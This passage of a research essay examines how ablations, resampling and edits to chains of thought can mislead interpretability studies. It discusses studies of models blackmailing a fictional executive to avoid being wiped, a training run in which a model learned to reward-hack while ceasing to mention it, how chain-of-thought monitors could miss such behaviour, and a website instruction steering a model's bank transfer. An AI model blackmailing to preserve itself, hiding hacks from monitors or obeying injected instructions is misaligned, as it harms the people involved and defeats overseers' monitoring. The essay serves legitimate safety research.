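Apart from the GPT-2 small sentences, the evidence comes from one task, in which the model gives a true-or-false verdict in a single word. Uncontrolled doses would make compensation look noisy, but Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiments on ordinary text, so whether such doses explain the noise in those experiments is untested. They also accept that real substitutes, which barely respond to the core in the ordinary run and become active only under ablation, could exist elsewhere. They conjecture that their account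 extends to ablations of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but present no evidence yet.

None of these experiments ablated part of a model while it was writing a chain of thought. A model doing so has more ways to recover, since it can also write the missing content again. But each forward pass uses the same components, so an ablation that has no effect is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose researchers suppress the activity representing a website's instruction to transfer money, and the model transfers it anyway. The instruction may have played no part, another component may also have carried it, or later components may have compensated for the loss. Suppressing the activity by degrees and recording the other components at each level would show whether any of them respond and whether they do so gradually.

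Finding a duplicate is harder because researchers have to know what to remove along with the first part. A model with a thousand candidate components has 499,500 possible pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Ahmad and colleagues mention a 2026 method, conditional co-ablation, that narrows the search. Researchers first remove the main components, then look for others whose removal now does more damage than it did before. This requires testing only about a thousand single removals, but the researchers must already know the main components, and a part whose removal had no effect is unlikely to be among them.

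## When removed reasoning is written again or used without being written

A chain of thought can contain duplicates too. Suppose a model is deciding whether to make a bank transfer, and its reasoning includes two sentences: "The user told me to follow this site's instructions" (A) and "This payee is on the user's approved list" (B). In this invented example, the model sends the money in 90% of runs when its reasoning contains A, B or both, and in 20% when it contains neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the rate unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 70 percentage points.

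The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the credit between them. The experimenter starts with neither sentence, adds them one at a time, records how much each raises the rate, and averages over every order of adding them. If A goes in before B, A adds 0.7 and B adds nothing. If B goes in before A, it is the other way round. Each sentence therefore gets

½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0 = 0.35

and the two values add up to the full 0.7, which single deletions missed entirely. But the Shapley value does not reveal that the sentences are redundant, because quite different arrangements give the same result:

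| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Loss from deleting one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both are needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

An experimenter who reports only Shapley values throws away the information that separates these cases.

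Researchers were already using Shapley values in 2023 to divide credit among the numbers in GPT-4's working. Critics objected that the method gives equal weight to every order in which sentences could be added, whereas a model writes its sentences in one order. If A comes before B on the page and only that order counts, A gets 0.7 and B gets nothing. This split fairly describes which sentence made the transfer likely in this run, while the Shapley values of 0.35 each better indicate which sentences could have done so. The Shapley calculation also requires a text with B but not A, which the model might never produce if it wrote B only because it had written A.

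The number of sentence combinations to test is another obstacle. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a model's solutions to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences. A text of that length has more than 10⁴³ possible combinations, so experimenters can sample only a few.

### How much of a chain can go

An approach that takes less computation is to delete steps one after another, without restoring any, for as long as the model still gets the answer right. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this with five open models on two sets of hard mathematics problems. They kept only problems that the model solved with its chain but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. They also removed any step that revealed the answer on its own, and everything after the point where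 the model could already answer. They counted a deletion as harmless if the model was still right in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened text a fairly high probability.

On average, only 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set. Nikankin and colleagues ordered the deletions by estimating, from the model's internals, how strongly each step influenced later ones. But a random order worked nearly as well, leaving 22% to 33%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chains and ranked the steps, more of the text remained than with a random order in all ten pairings of model and problem set. So even a strong model was poor at identifying from the text which steps the answer needed.

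This is good evidence that a model can answer without most of its steps, as long as the right ones remain. But whether a step can be removed depends on which other steps are still there. In the bank-transfer example, this procedure would delete whichever sentence it tried first and keep the other, though neither matters more. Nikankin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not labeling steps they deleted in the later rounds.

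The model also wrote the surviving steps with the deleted steps in its context. A deleted step may have led the model to a surviving one, and the procedure would not detect this because the model does not write the chain again after the deletion.

### Recovery from edited steps

If the model writes the rest of the chain after an edit, it can detect and repair the damage. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their open models could solve. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each chain, discarded everything after the edit and had the same model continue eight times. Some edits were meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step by another model. Others inserted random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a wrong step, an invented theorem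 or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The pattern was similar in science and logic. In the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps in a row, letting the model write a paragraph after each. Accuracy for four of the models was:

| Model | After one wrong step | After five |
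|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

Models often write out the repair. After reading a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. The share jumped after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

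Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism. The best evidence is an experiment in which they added the word "Wait" immediately after the edit. When the edit was an unrelated chain of thought inserted early on, the share of logic problems that the models usually got right rose by 21 percentage points. When the edit was a wrong step, the share rose by less than one point. Most models already scored almost perfectly after a wrong step, so they had little room to improve, but the role of doubt in correcting errors is still less certain than its role in returning to the subject.

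Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although other researchers use it as a harmless control. The paraphrases kept the meaning in at least 92% of the chains that GPT-5.1 checked, but they expressed only half as much doubt as the originals. The models then continued in the same confident style, and most wrote much less. A good control edit for a reasoning model therefore has to preserve expressions of doubt as well as the mathematics.

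Recovery depends mainly on the model that continues the chain. When QwQ-32B took over edited chains from the 1.5-billion-weight model, it usually got 97% of the problems right. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67%. A strong model can return to the unedited question and work out the answer again, so getting the same answer after an edit is weak evidence of whether the model would have used the original step. Von Recum and colleagues also selected problems that the models could solve, whether or not they needed a chain of thought to do so.

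After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote chains that were 9% to 32% longer on average, so a model could have done a good deal of extra work even when its answer didn't change. The extra length is a sign that the change disturbed the model, but not that the model relied on the lost step, since an irrelevant paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened the chains by at least half. How hard the lost content is to replace also matters. A model can restore a miscopied digit by looking back at the question. But if it restores a result that originally took a page of working, and writes no working this time, it probably had another source for that result.

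### Removing an idea until it stays away

A model can rewrite what an experimenter deletes, so one remedy is to let it continue and check whether it does. In resampling, the experimenter keeps the text up to a chosen point and has the model continue from there many times. Bogdan and colleagues compared 100 continuations that began with a given sentence to 100 that began from just before it. In the second group, the model often wrote almost the same sentence again, and those runs can't be used to study the effect of its absence. The researchers therefore kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, as judged by a program that scores the similarity of sentences.

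Resampling changed which sentences seemed important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer, calculations had the largest effect. When they resampled, the largest effects came from sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step. They suggest that earlier sentences may already determine the calculations. If the plan is to start the sum 204 + 443 by adding 400 to 204, the model will write 604 almost every time that sentence is resampled, whereas a different plan can change everything that follows.

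Their filter examines only the sentence that replaces the original. The model could still express the deleted idea three sentences later, and the experimenter would then be comparing two sets of runs that both contain it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly:

1. They delete the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
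2. They search the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, they delete it too and have the model continue from there.
4. They stop when the idea no longer returns.

The number of times the idea comes back before it stays away is the sentence's resilience. An idea with high resilience is one that the rest of the context keeps producing. Resilience alone does not show that the idea affects the outcome, so Macar and colleagues also measure

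D(outcomes when the idea never returns ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, with *p* the probability of an outcome in the runs without the idea and *q* its probability in the runs with the sentence. It is zero if the two sets of runs have the same outcomes in the same proportions. For scale, if there are only two outcomes and one of them moves from 50% to 54%, D is about 0.003.

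### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed to test whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Emails in Alex's inbox show that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair and would do anything to keep it secret. Only Kyle can stop the wipe, everyone else in charge is unreachable, and Alex's session begins at 4:53 pm.

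The researchers collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and resampled each sentence 100 times. A language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by their role in the reasoning, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, making a plan, or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

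When Macar and colleagues removed each sentence only once, all these kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. But when they removed sentences repeatedly, those about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing for good after roughly one to four removals. These sentences also had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans, such as one to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, had a larger effect. In a separate test, adding sentences about self-preservation to the reasoning barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail.

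The labelling model was instructed to class a plan as self-preservation if the plan emphasised survival. This may have put some influential plans in the self-preservation group, which would have raised that group's measured effect. The effect was still tiny, which makes the result more convincing.

The larger effect of plans is harder to interpret. The measure compares the original runs with runs in which nothing like the plan ever appears again. Runs in which the model never again writes anything like "threaten to expose the affair" are, almost by definition, less likely to end in that threat. Some of the difference may therefore come from selecting those runs rather than from the planning sentence. The same selection should have exaggerated the effect of self-preservation sentences, if runs in which the model stops writing about survival are also less likely to end in resistance. This is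 another reason to trust the finding that those sentences have little effect.

### Rationalisation or unwritten motive

Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation are more like rationalisations than causes, meaning the model writes them to justify something it would have done anyway. There is good evidence that these sentences had little influence on the blackmail. But a wish to avoid the wipe could have caused the blackmail even if writing "My primary goal is survival" did not.

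The input still contains the emails announcing the wipe and the instructions telling Alex to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Whatever motive they create is available to the model at every token, whether or not it writes the motive down. As in the money-transfer example, deleting the stated motive does not remove its source.

The motive can also remain in the text. A plan to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe" includes the aim of surviving, though a program comparing whole sentences might not match it with "My primary goal is survival". And the measure covers only the text from the deleted sentence onwards. If the model wrote "Must prevent wipe at all costs" near the beginning and expressed the same thought again later, deleting the later sentence leaves the earlier one in every run. Analysing only the first sentence in each chain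 that expresses the thought would remove this second problem.

The test in which Macar and colleagues added sentences has a similar weakness. If the emails already give the model its full motive, restating that motive would not strengthen it.

Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation is at work, because they observed only the text. They still count it as evidence against the motive, arguing that a model reasoning about a complex situation often has to write its goals down. That argument is strongest for a goal the model has to work out over many steps, but in this scenario the emails already supply the threat. The model may need its chain of thought to devise the blackmail, yet the threat could influence the model without being written there. Similarly, the models that Bürger and colleagues studied needed a chain of thought to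 reach a diagnosis, but the patient's sex could affect the diagnosis without being mentioned.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests how an unwritten motive might act. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job applicants, using eight résumés and changing only the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such tasks, but the names can change how often they say yes. Differences in the kinds of sentence that appeared in chains for Black women and chains for White men accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified, for example, pushed the model towards no. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression, so it does not prove that the names affected decisions through these sentences, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. But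 it is consistent with an unmentioned factor changing which reasons the model writes, and those reasons then changing the decision. Their work on hints that models follow without mentioning them also suggests this.

In the blackmail scenario, a wish to avoid the wipe could make the model more likely to notice Kyle's affair and plan a threat. Deleting a remark about survival would then have little effect, while deleting the plan would have a larger one, which is what Macar and colleagues found. The results would look the same if the motive played no part and the remark was irrelevant to what the model did.

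To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the motive itself. They could remove the wipe from the emails and leave the affair, but then blackmail would have nothing to achieve, so a fall in blackmail would be hard to interpret. A more informative version would keep the wipe and vary what it threatens. If the emails said that Alex's replacement would pursue exactly the same goals, and the models resorted to blackmail as often as before, that would suggest a concern with survival itself. If the rate fell sharply, the goals would seem to matter more. (A model could also suspect that the whole scenario was a test without writing so.)

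### When training removes the words

An accident at Google shows another way a model's written reasoning can stop matching its behavior. AI companies train models on automatically scored tasks, and models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend. Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

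Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

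If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling from about 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, because features associated with hacking are not a count of hacks. But it suggests that the 61% fall greatly overstates how many hacks the model had stopped disclosing. Much of the fall may have come from chains that still mentioned the hack, but in fewer words.

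Google also did a similar run with the reasoning hidden, and the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. The earlier silence about hacks was therefore probably caused by the pressure on the reasoning, rather than by a general tendency of models to stop mentioning hacks as training goes on.

Training changed the model's weights, so this was not an ablation. The model had many rounds of training to learn other ways to hack, much as an animal tested long after brain surgery has had time to find another way to do a task. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to hack without discussing it, at least for some hacks, but not that the original model could have hacked just as well without the words.

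A sentence that has almost no effect on the outcome should be especially easy to train away. If the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario are like that, penalizing them could make them disappear without changing the rate of blackmail. A monitor trained to detect talk of survival would then miss most of the blackmail. A monitor that looked for the plan would be more likely to catch it, because the model depends more on the plan.

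## When the edit itself changes how the model works

Adult male zebra finches court with a song they learn when young and then repeat almost identically. A brain region called HVC generates the song's timing, and a nearby region called Nif sends HVC excitatory signals. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs had hardly changed. But when they silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that suppresses nerve cells, the birds sang something like the babbling of a young bird that is still learning.

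Birds can sing without Nif, although the drug experiment on its own suggests that Nif produces the song. The problem was in HVC. Birds that have lost HVC babble in much the same way as the drugged birds, and the drug had not simply leaked there, since injections slightly above Nif and closer to HVC had no effect. Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost most of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity dropped immediately and came back over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, but not just after a sudden loss of input. The birds with damage on both sides had not sung before they recovered, so they had not relearned the song. Simulations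 suggested that HVC's neurons had adjusted their own excitability, though other mechanisms are possible.

Neurologists have an older name, diaschisis, for a temporary loss of function in a part of the brain far from the injury. Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive if it supplies information essential to a behavior, and permissive if the behavior needs the region's activity but gets no essential information from it. Nif seems to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. The size of the disturbance may also matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) reports that manipulating Nif's connections to HVC with light for 200 milliseconds at a time did not disrupt the song in four birds.

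A sudden deficit is not always a side effect, however. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence their primary visual cortex in three stages:

1. They silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice did badly on those trials.
2. They kept it silent throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice had largely recovered.
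3. They went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the mice did badly again.

If the visual cortex had been merely permissive, and a downstream region had learned to work without it, the mice should have been able to do the task in the third stage. They could not, so the visual cortex is probably what mice normally use for this task, though they can use another route when it stays silent.

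A language model with fixed weights can't recover in this way, so a component that is only permissive will look indispensable however long the experimenter waits. But the experimenter can remove the information a component carries while keeping its usual level of output, which Otchy and colleagues could not easily do in a bird. Setting the component's output to its average does roughly this. If a behavior survives when the output is set to its average but not when it is set to zero, the component may have been permissive for that behavior, as Nif is for song.

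### An altered number in a sum

In the songbirds, the intervention created an effect that made the region seem more important than it was. Kang and colleagues found a case where an intervention hid an effect instead. They wrote 256 chains of thought for GPT-OSS-20B, identical except for the numbers. The chain for 204 + 443 includes "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644". They changed the second 604 to 404 and checked whether the model then wrote 444. It did only 21.1% of the time, well below the 39.3% average across all five kinds of step they tested, which suggests that the model makes little use of the written 604.

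But the altered text reads "= 604, 404 + 40 =", so the two copies of the number disagree. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model followed the change every time, even though "204 + 400 = 404" is wrong. When they changed only the first copy, the model followed the change 9.4% of the time. The model therefore depends heavily on the written number when the copies agree, but when they disagree, it usually gets the result another way, probably by working back from the original question.

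This could be ordinary redundancy, where the model reads whichever copy is intact. Two further experiments suggest that the edit also changes how the model processes the text.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues left the text alone and replaced the activity at the second 604, one layer at a time, with activity from a run on 204 + 243, where the number really was 404. Replacing it at layers 5 to 19 usually made the model follow the change, while replacing it earlier or later usually did not. The failure at late layers is easy to explain, because by then the model has already used the number. The failure at early layers is more surprising. An early change affects everything that later layers compute from the number, so it should have at least as much effect as a change in the middle layers.

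One explanation is that the early layers compare the number with the rest of the text and mark it as suspect if it doesn't fit. Activity taken from layer 5 or above of the other run would not carry this mark, because the number fitted the text in that run. Replacing the activity at every layer up to a given one produced nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the mark, if there is one, is at the altered number itself.

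The other experiment concerned attention patterns, which show how much information each token takes from each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded these patterns in 20 other sums, with and without an edit, and then forced them on the model as it read the 256 edited sums:

| Attention while the model read the edited sum | How often it gave the altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
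| Held to patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Held to patterns from other edited sums | 14.7% |

With its usual pattern of attention, the model mostly followed the altered number. The last row is an essential control, because forcing any foreign pattern on a model might change its answers. Patterns from edited runs had no such effect, so the effect depended on the pattern coming from a normal run. Together with the layer experiment, this is good evidence that the model detects that something is wrong and then takes less information from the altered number. The 21.1% therefore probably understates how much the model uses that number when it hasn't been altered.

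A model can "detect" an edit without representing that an experimenter has changed its reasoning. People make mistakes when they write, so a model trained on their text has to learn to handle numbers that don't match. The experiment still goes wrong, because an unedited run contains no mismatch to handle.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the mark directly. Other researchers had found a direction in a model's activity that makes it backtrack more often in its reasoning, which can be read as doubt. Subtracting this direction at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random changes of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activity was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. Subtracting the direction may simply make a model accept whatever it reads. Kang and colleagues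 call these results inconclusive about how the model marks an edit.

### When the model writes on after the edit

In those experiments, the model had to produce only the next number. Kang and colleagues also let it write the rest of the chain, and sorted 60 continuations by hand. In 44, the model openly corrected the error ("112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212"). In two, it followed the error to a wrong answer. The remaining 14 are the clearest evidence that the model had another source for the answer. In six, it added a step whose only purpose was to get back to the right total, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the other eight, the working led to a wrong total, but the model gave the right one anyway.

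These results expose a weakness in the mistake test that Lanham and colleagues used, which counts how often the final answer stays the same. A model may be using the written working whether it corrects an error or follows it, but its answer changes only if it follows the error. A correction is also hard to interpret. The model may have checked the step, or it may already have had the final total and detected that the step would not lead there. In either case, the continuation shows how the model reasons after finding an error, which may differ from how it would have reasoned without one.

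### What a single task leaves open

The attention experiment is the best evidence that editing written reasoning can change the mechanism being tested, but it mainly concerns one step in one kind of sum. A few other steps showed similar results, most of them weaker. Forcing attention patterns on the model could also disrupt it. At the first addition, patterns from edited runs often made it write seemingly random numbers. At the step that states the total, both kinds of pattern made it follow the altered number less often than when its attention was not forced. The 73.3% is therefore not a clean measure of how much the model normally relies on the number, though it may well be closer than 21.1%.

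Kang and colleagues also used chains with fixed wording that the model had not written. This kept the numbers aligned across sums, but it made even the "unedited" runs somewhat artificial. With other prompts, and with a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, most steps followed the altered number either nearly always or hardly ever. The small model followed it much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did.

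In three-digit addition, the model can often reach the result without its working. On a task where it could not, it might detect an edit and still have to use the altered text. Kang and colleagues suspect that the problem would persist on harder tasks, since each step of a long task may be easy. That is plausible as long as the model can easily redo each step.

### Text the model would not have written

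The altered 404 is an extreme example of a common problem. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. Most experiments that insert a mistake or a handwritten sentence use off-policy edits.

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and a similar whistleblowing scenario. For the off-policy edits, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run. For the on-policy edits, they resampled from the chosen point and picked continuations that expressed the intended meaning.

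The off-policy sentences had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior completely. The table gives the percentage of insertions after which the next 128 characters showed no sign of an effect, and the percentage after which they showed a change of plan:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
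|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, even though they were in its own style. The effect seems to depend on whether the sentence fits the reasoning just before it. But in the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than the others, so most of their advantage must have come later. Perhaps the model was less likely to abandon the new direction when the sentence fitted.

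A language model's only record of having written a sentence is the text itself. If an experimenter typed in the same sentence that resampling would have produced, the model would continue in the same way. The different effects must therefore come from differences in the sentences, which may include content as well as fit. A resampled doubt might say why threatening Kyle would backfire, while a handwritten one might express only general unease. Macar and colleagues matched sentences by a numerical measure of similar meaning, which is a fairly loose control for how persuasive they are.

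Even so, the comparison means we can't conclude that the model's reasoning has no influence on what it does just because a handwritten warning leaves the rate of blackmail unchanged. A warning that arose from the reasoning might have changed the rate. This objection is weaker against the finding that statements about self-preservation have little effect than against most findings, because Macar and colleagues found little effect with resampled sentences too.

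### Can models tell that their reasoning has changed?

Asking a model is probably not a reliable way to find out whether an edit has disturbed it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models chains of thought, half of them altered, and warned the models that the chains might have been changed. The models were usually only modestly better than chance at identifying the altered chains, and often no better. This was true on two sets of multiple-choice questions even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain. Without a warning, the models performed at chance.

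Obvious intrusions were an exception. When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted one irrelevant step, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step was missing. They were also no better at finding changes in their own chains than in other models' chains, so they seem to spot odd reasoning in general rather than recognise their own.

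Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some commercial models detect inserted text more often. They asked models for harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the preferences that stayed the same however they worded the question. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, as though the model had written it. When the text took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of it as not its own, and it never made that judgment about text it had written. Other ways of asking raised its detection rate to as much as 95%.

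Opus 4.5 also returned to its original preference 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it had not identified the inserted text as foreign. Across models, detecting the text and resisting it were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). A style mismatch mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while a preference mismatch mainly affected whether they went along with it. A model can therefore resist inserted text without noticing the edit. It may still have the preference that the text argued against, much as it still has the original question after someone changes a number in its working.

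Models almost never mention an edit unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced part of a conversation and asked 14 models to continue it, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement. A model's silence is therefore poor evidence that an edit had no side effects. Asking the model directly is not much better. GPT-OSS-20B shifted its attention after an edit, but GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model in the same family, could seldom say whether its text had changed. The tasks were different, but a model clearly can react to an edit without being able to report it.

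Detection also depends on cues unrelated to the reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software added hidden formatting tags to inserted messages. Opus 4.5's output gave the tags as a reason for denying it had written the text, and removing them changed how often it denied authorship. Experimenters can check for such cues with a sham edit, which passes the model's own unaltered text through the same software.

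The problem is especially serious for safety tests that insert misconduct into a model's record and check whether the model continues it. Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted record in 88% of cases, so a good result might show only that the model does not continue misconduct it doesn't regard as its own. However, Wang and colleagues had no examples of misconduct the model had really committed, so they could not tell whether it recognised the insertion or would have disowned any record of misconduct.

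### Activity outside its normal range

Edits to internal activity can also create states that never occur in ordinary runs. A height of 195 cm is normal for a person, and so is a weight of 45 kg, but the combination is not. Similarly, an edit can give a component values that are each ordinary but never normally occur together.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose a model's activity has only two coordinates, and in ordinary runs it always falls within a circle of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, one run is at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*), both on the edge. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the second, the result is (*r*, *r*). Its distance from the centre is

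√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2 ≈ 1.41*r*

which is well outside the circle. The same thing happens with almost any shape if the experimenter combines enough pairs of runs. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, because there every combination of permitted values is itself permitted.

Grant and colleagues then examined three common ways of altering activity in real models, and all three pushed it away from its normal range. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. As a baseline, they measured the distance between sets of ordinary activity, because two samples of ordinary runs never match perfectly.

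Unusual activity is not necessarily a problem. If the next layer multiplies its input *h* by a table of weights *W*, and the edit adds a change *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*

and the layer's output is exactly what it would have been. The change could still mislead someone who was studying how individual weights contribute to that output, so whether it does harm depends on the claim. It does harm if it activates a pathway that ordinary runs never use. That pathway may produce the very answer the experimenter predicted, which looks like confirmation. Or it may change some other behavior that the experiment doesn't measure.

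### How a dormant pathway gives a false positive

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains one way an edit can change how a model works. Researchers often suspect that a model represents a fact or an intention as a direction in its activity, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons. To test a direction, they replace the activity along it in one run with the activity along it from another, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the model uses that direction.

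The conclusion fails if the chosen direction is a mixture of two others. One is disconnected: it differs between the two runs, but nothing later in the model reads it. The other is dormant: it could change the output, but it has the same value in both runs. With made-up numbers, let the amounts be:

| | Disconnected | Dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6 | 0 |
| Run B | 2 | 0 |
| Run B after the change along the mixture | 4 | 2 |

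The chosen direction is an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant parts. The runs differ by 4 in the disconnected part, so matching run B to run A along the mixture adds 2 to each part. The dormant part, which was 0 in both runs, is now 2. Later layers respond to the dormant part, so the output may change just as the experimenter predicted. The model is capable of producing that change through this pathway, but neither ordinary run used it.

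Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model processing sentences about who receives an object. The direction lay in a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task, yet changing activity along it altered the output as if it carried the positions of the names. They found the same illusion when a model recalled facts. This may explain why other researchers could make a model state a new fact by editing weights where the old fact did not seem to be stored.

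Alternatively, the block might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, and the edit might separate them. Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron whose two effects seem to cancel in this way, so the idea isn't far-fetched. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely as a general explanation. Their results suggest that nearly every block between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a direction, and it would be strange for the model to have a hidden pair of opposing signals in all those places.

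Silencing some cells in a brain can likewise change what other cells do. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. When researchers silenced the hippocampus cells that had been active there, a different group of previously quiet cells became active, and the mice lost their preference for the place. The silenced cells mattered, but the mice may have lost the preference partly because of what the newly active cells did.

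A researcher testing a stated motive might search for a direction that stops a model from transferring money and then label it "the website's instruction". That label may be wrong, because a search based only on effects on behavior can find a dormant pathway as easily as one the model was already using. This is the opposite of the error in the arithmetic experiment, where the edit made a real influence look weak.

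### Checks and their costs

Replacing the whole block is an easy way to test for a dormant pathway. In the numerical example, copying everything from run A into run B gives 6 and 0. The dormant part stays at 0, so the output does not change. If replacing one direction has a large effect and replacing the entire block has almost none, the direction's effect may come from a dormant pathway. The researcher can also remove the disconnected part from the direction and test what is left. In the example, the output would not change, because the dormant part is the same in both runs. This second test requires knowing what can affect later layers, which is possible for some parts of a model but more difficult for others.

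Neither test proves that a direction is real. Makelov and colleagues also give a successful example from the same task, a direction in the main stream of activity that passes from layer to layer. They accepted it partly because earlier work had traced which components write and read the information about names, and further experiments on those components gave consistent results. Gathering this evidence takes much more work than a single replacement, and few of the behaviors that matter for safety have been traced in such detail.

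Measuring how far an edit pushes activity from its normal range takes less effort, provided the researcher has enough ordinary runs for comparison. A large distance is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by training the method that finds directions with a penalty for producing activity unlike the model's own. In a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the distance without making the method less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also helped the method work on cases unlike those used in training. The penalty discourages all unusual activity, including the harmless kind, and Grant and colleagues present it as a first step.

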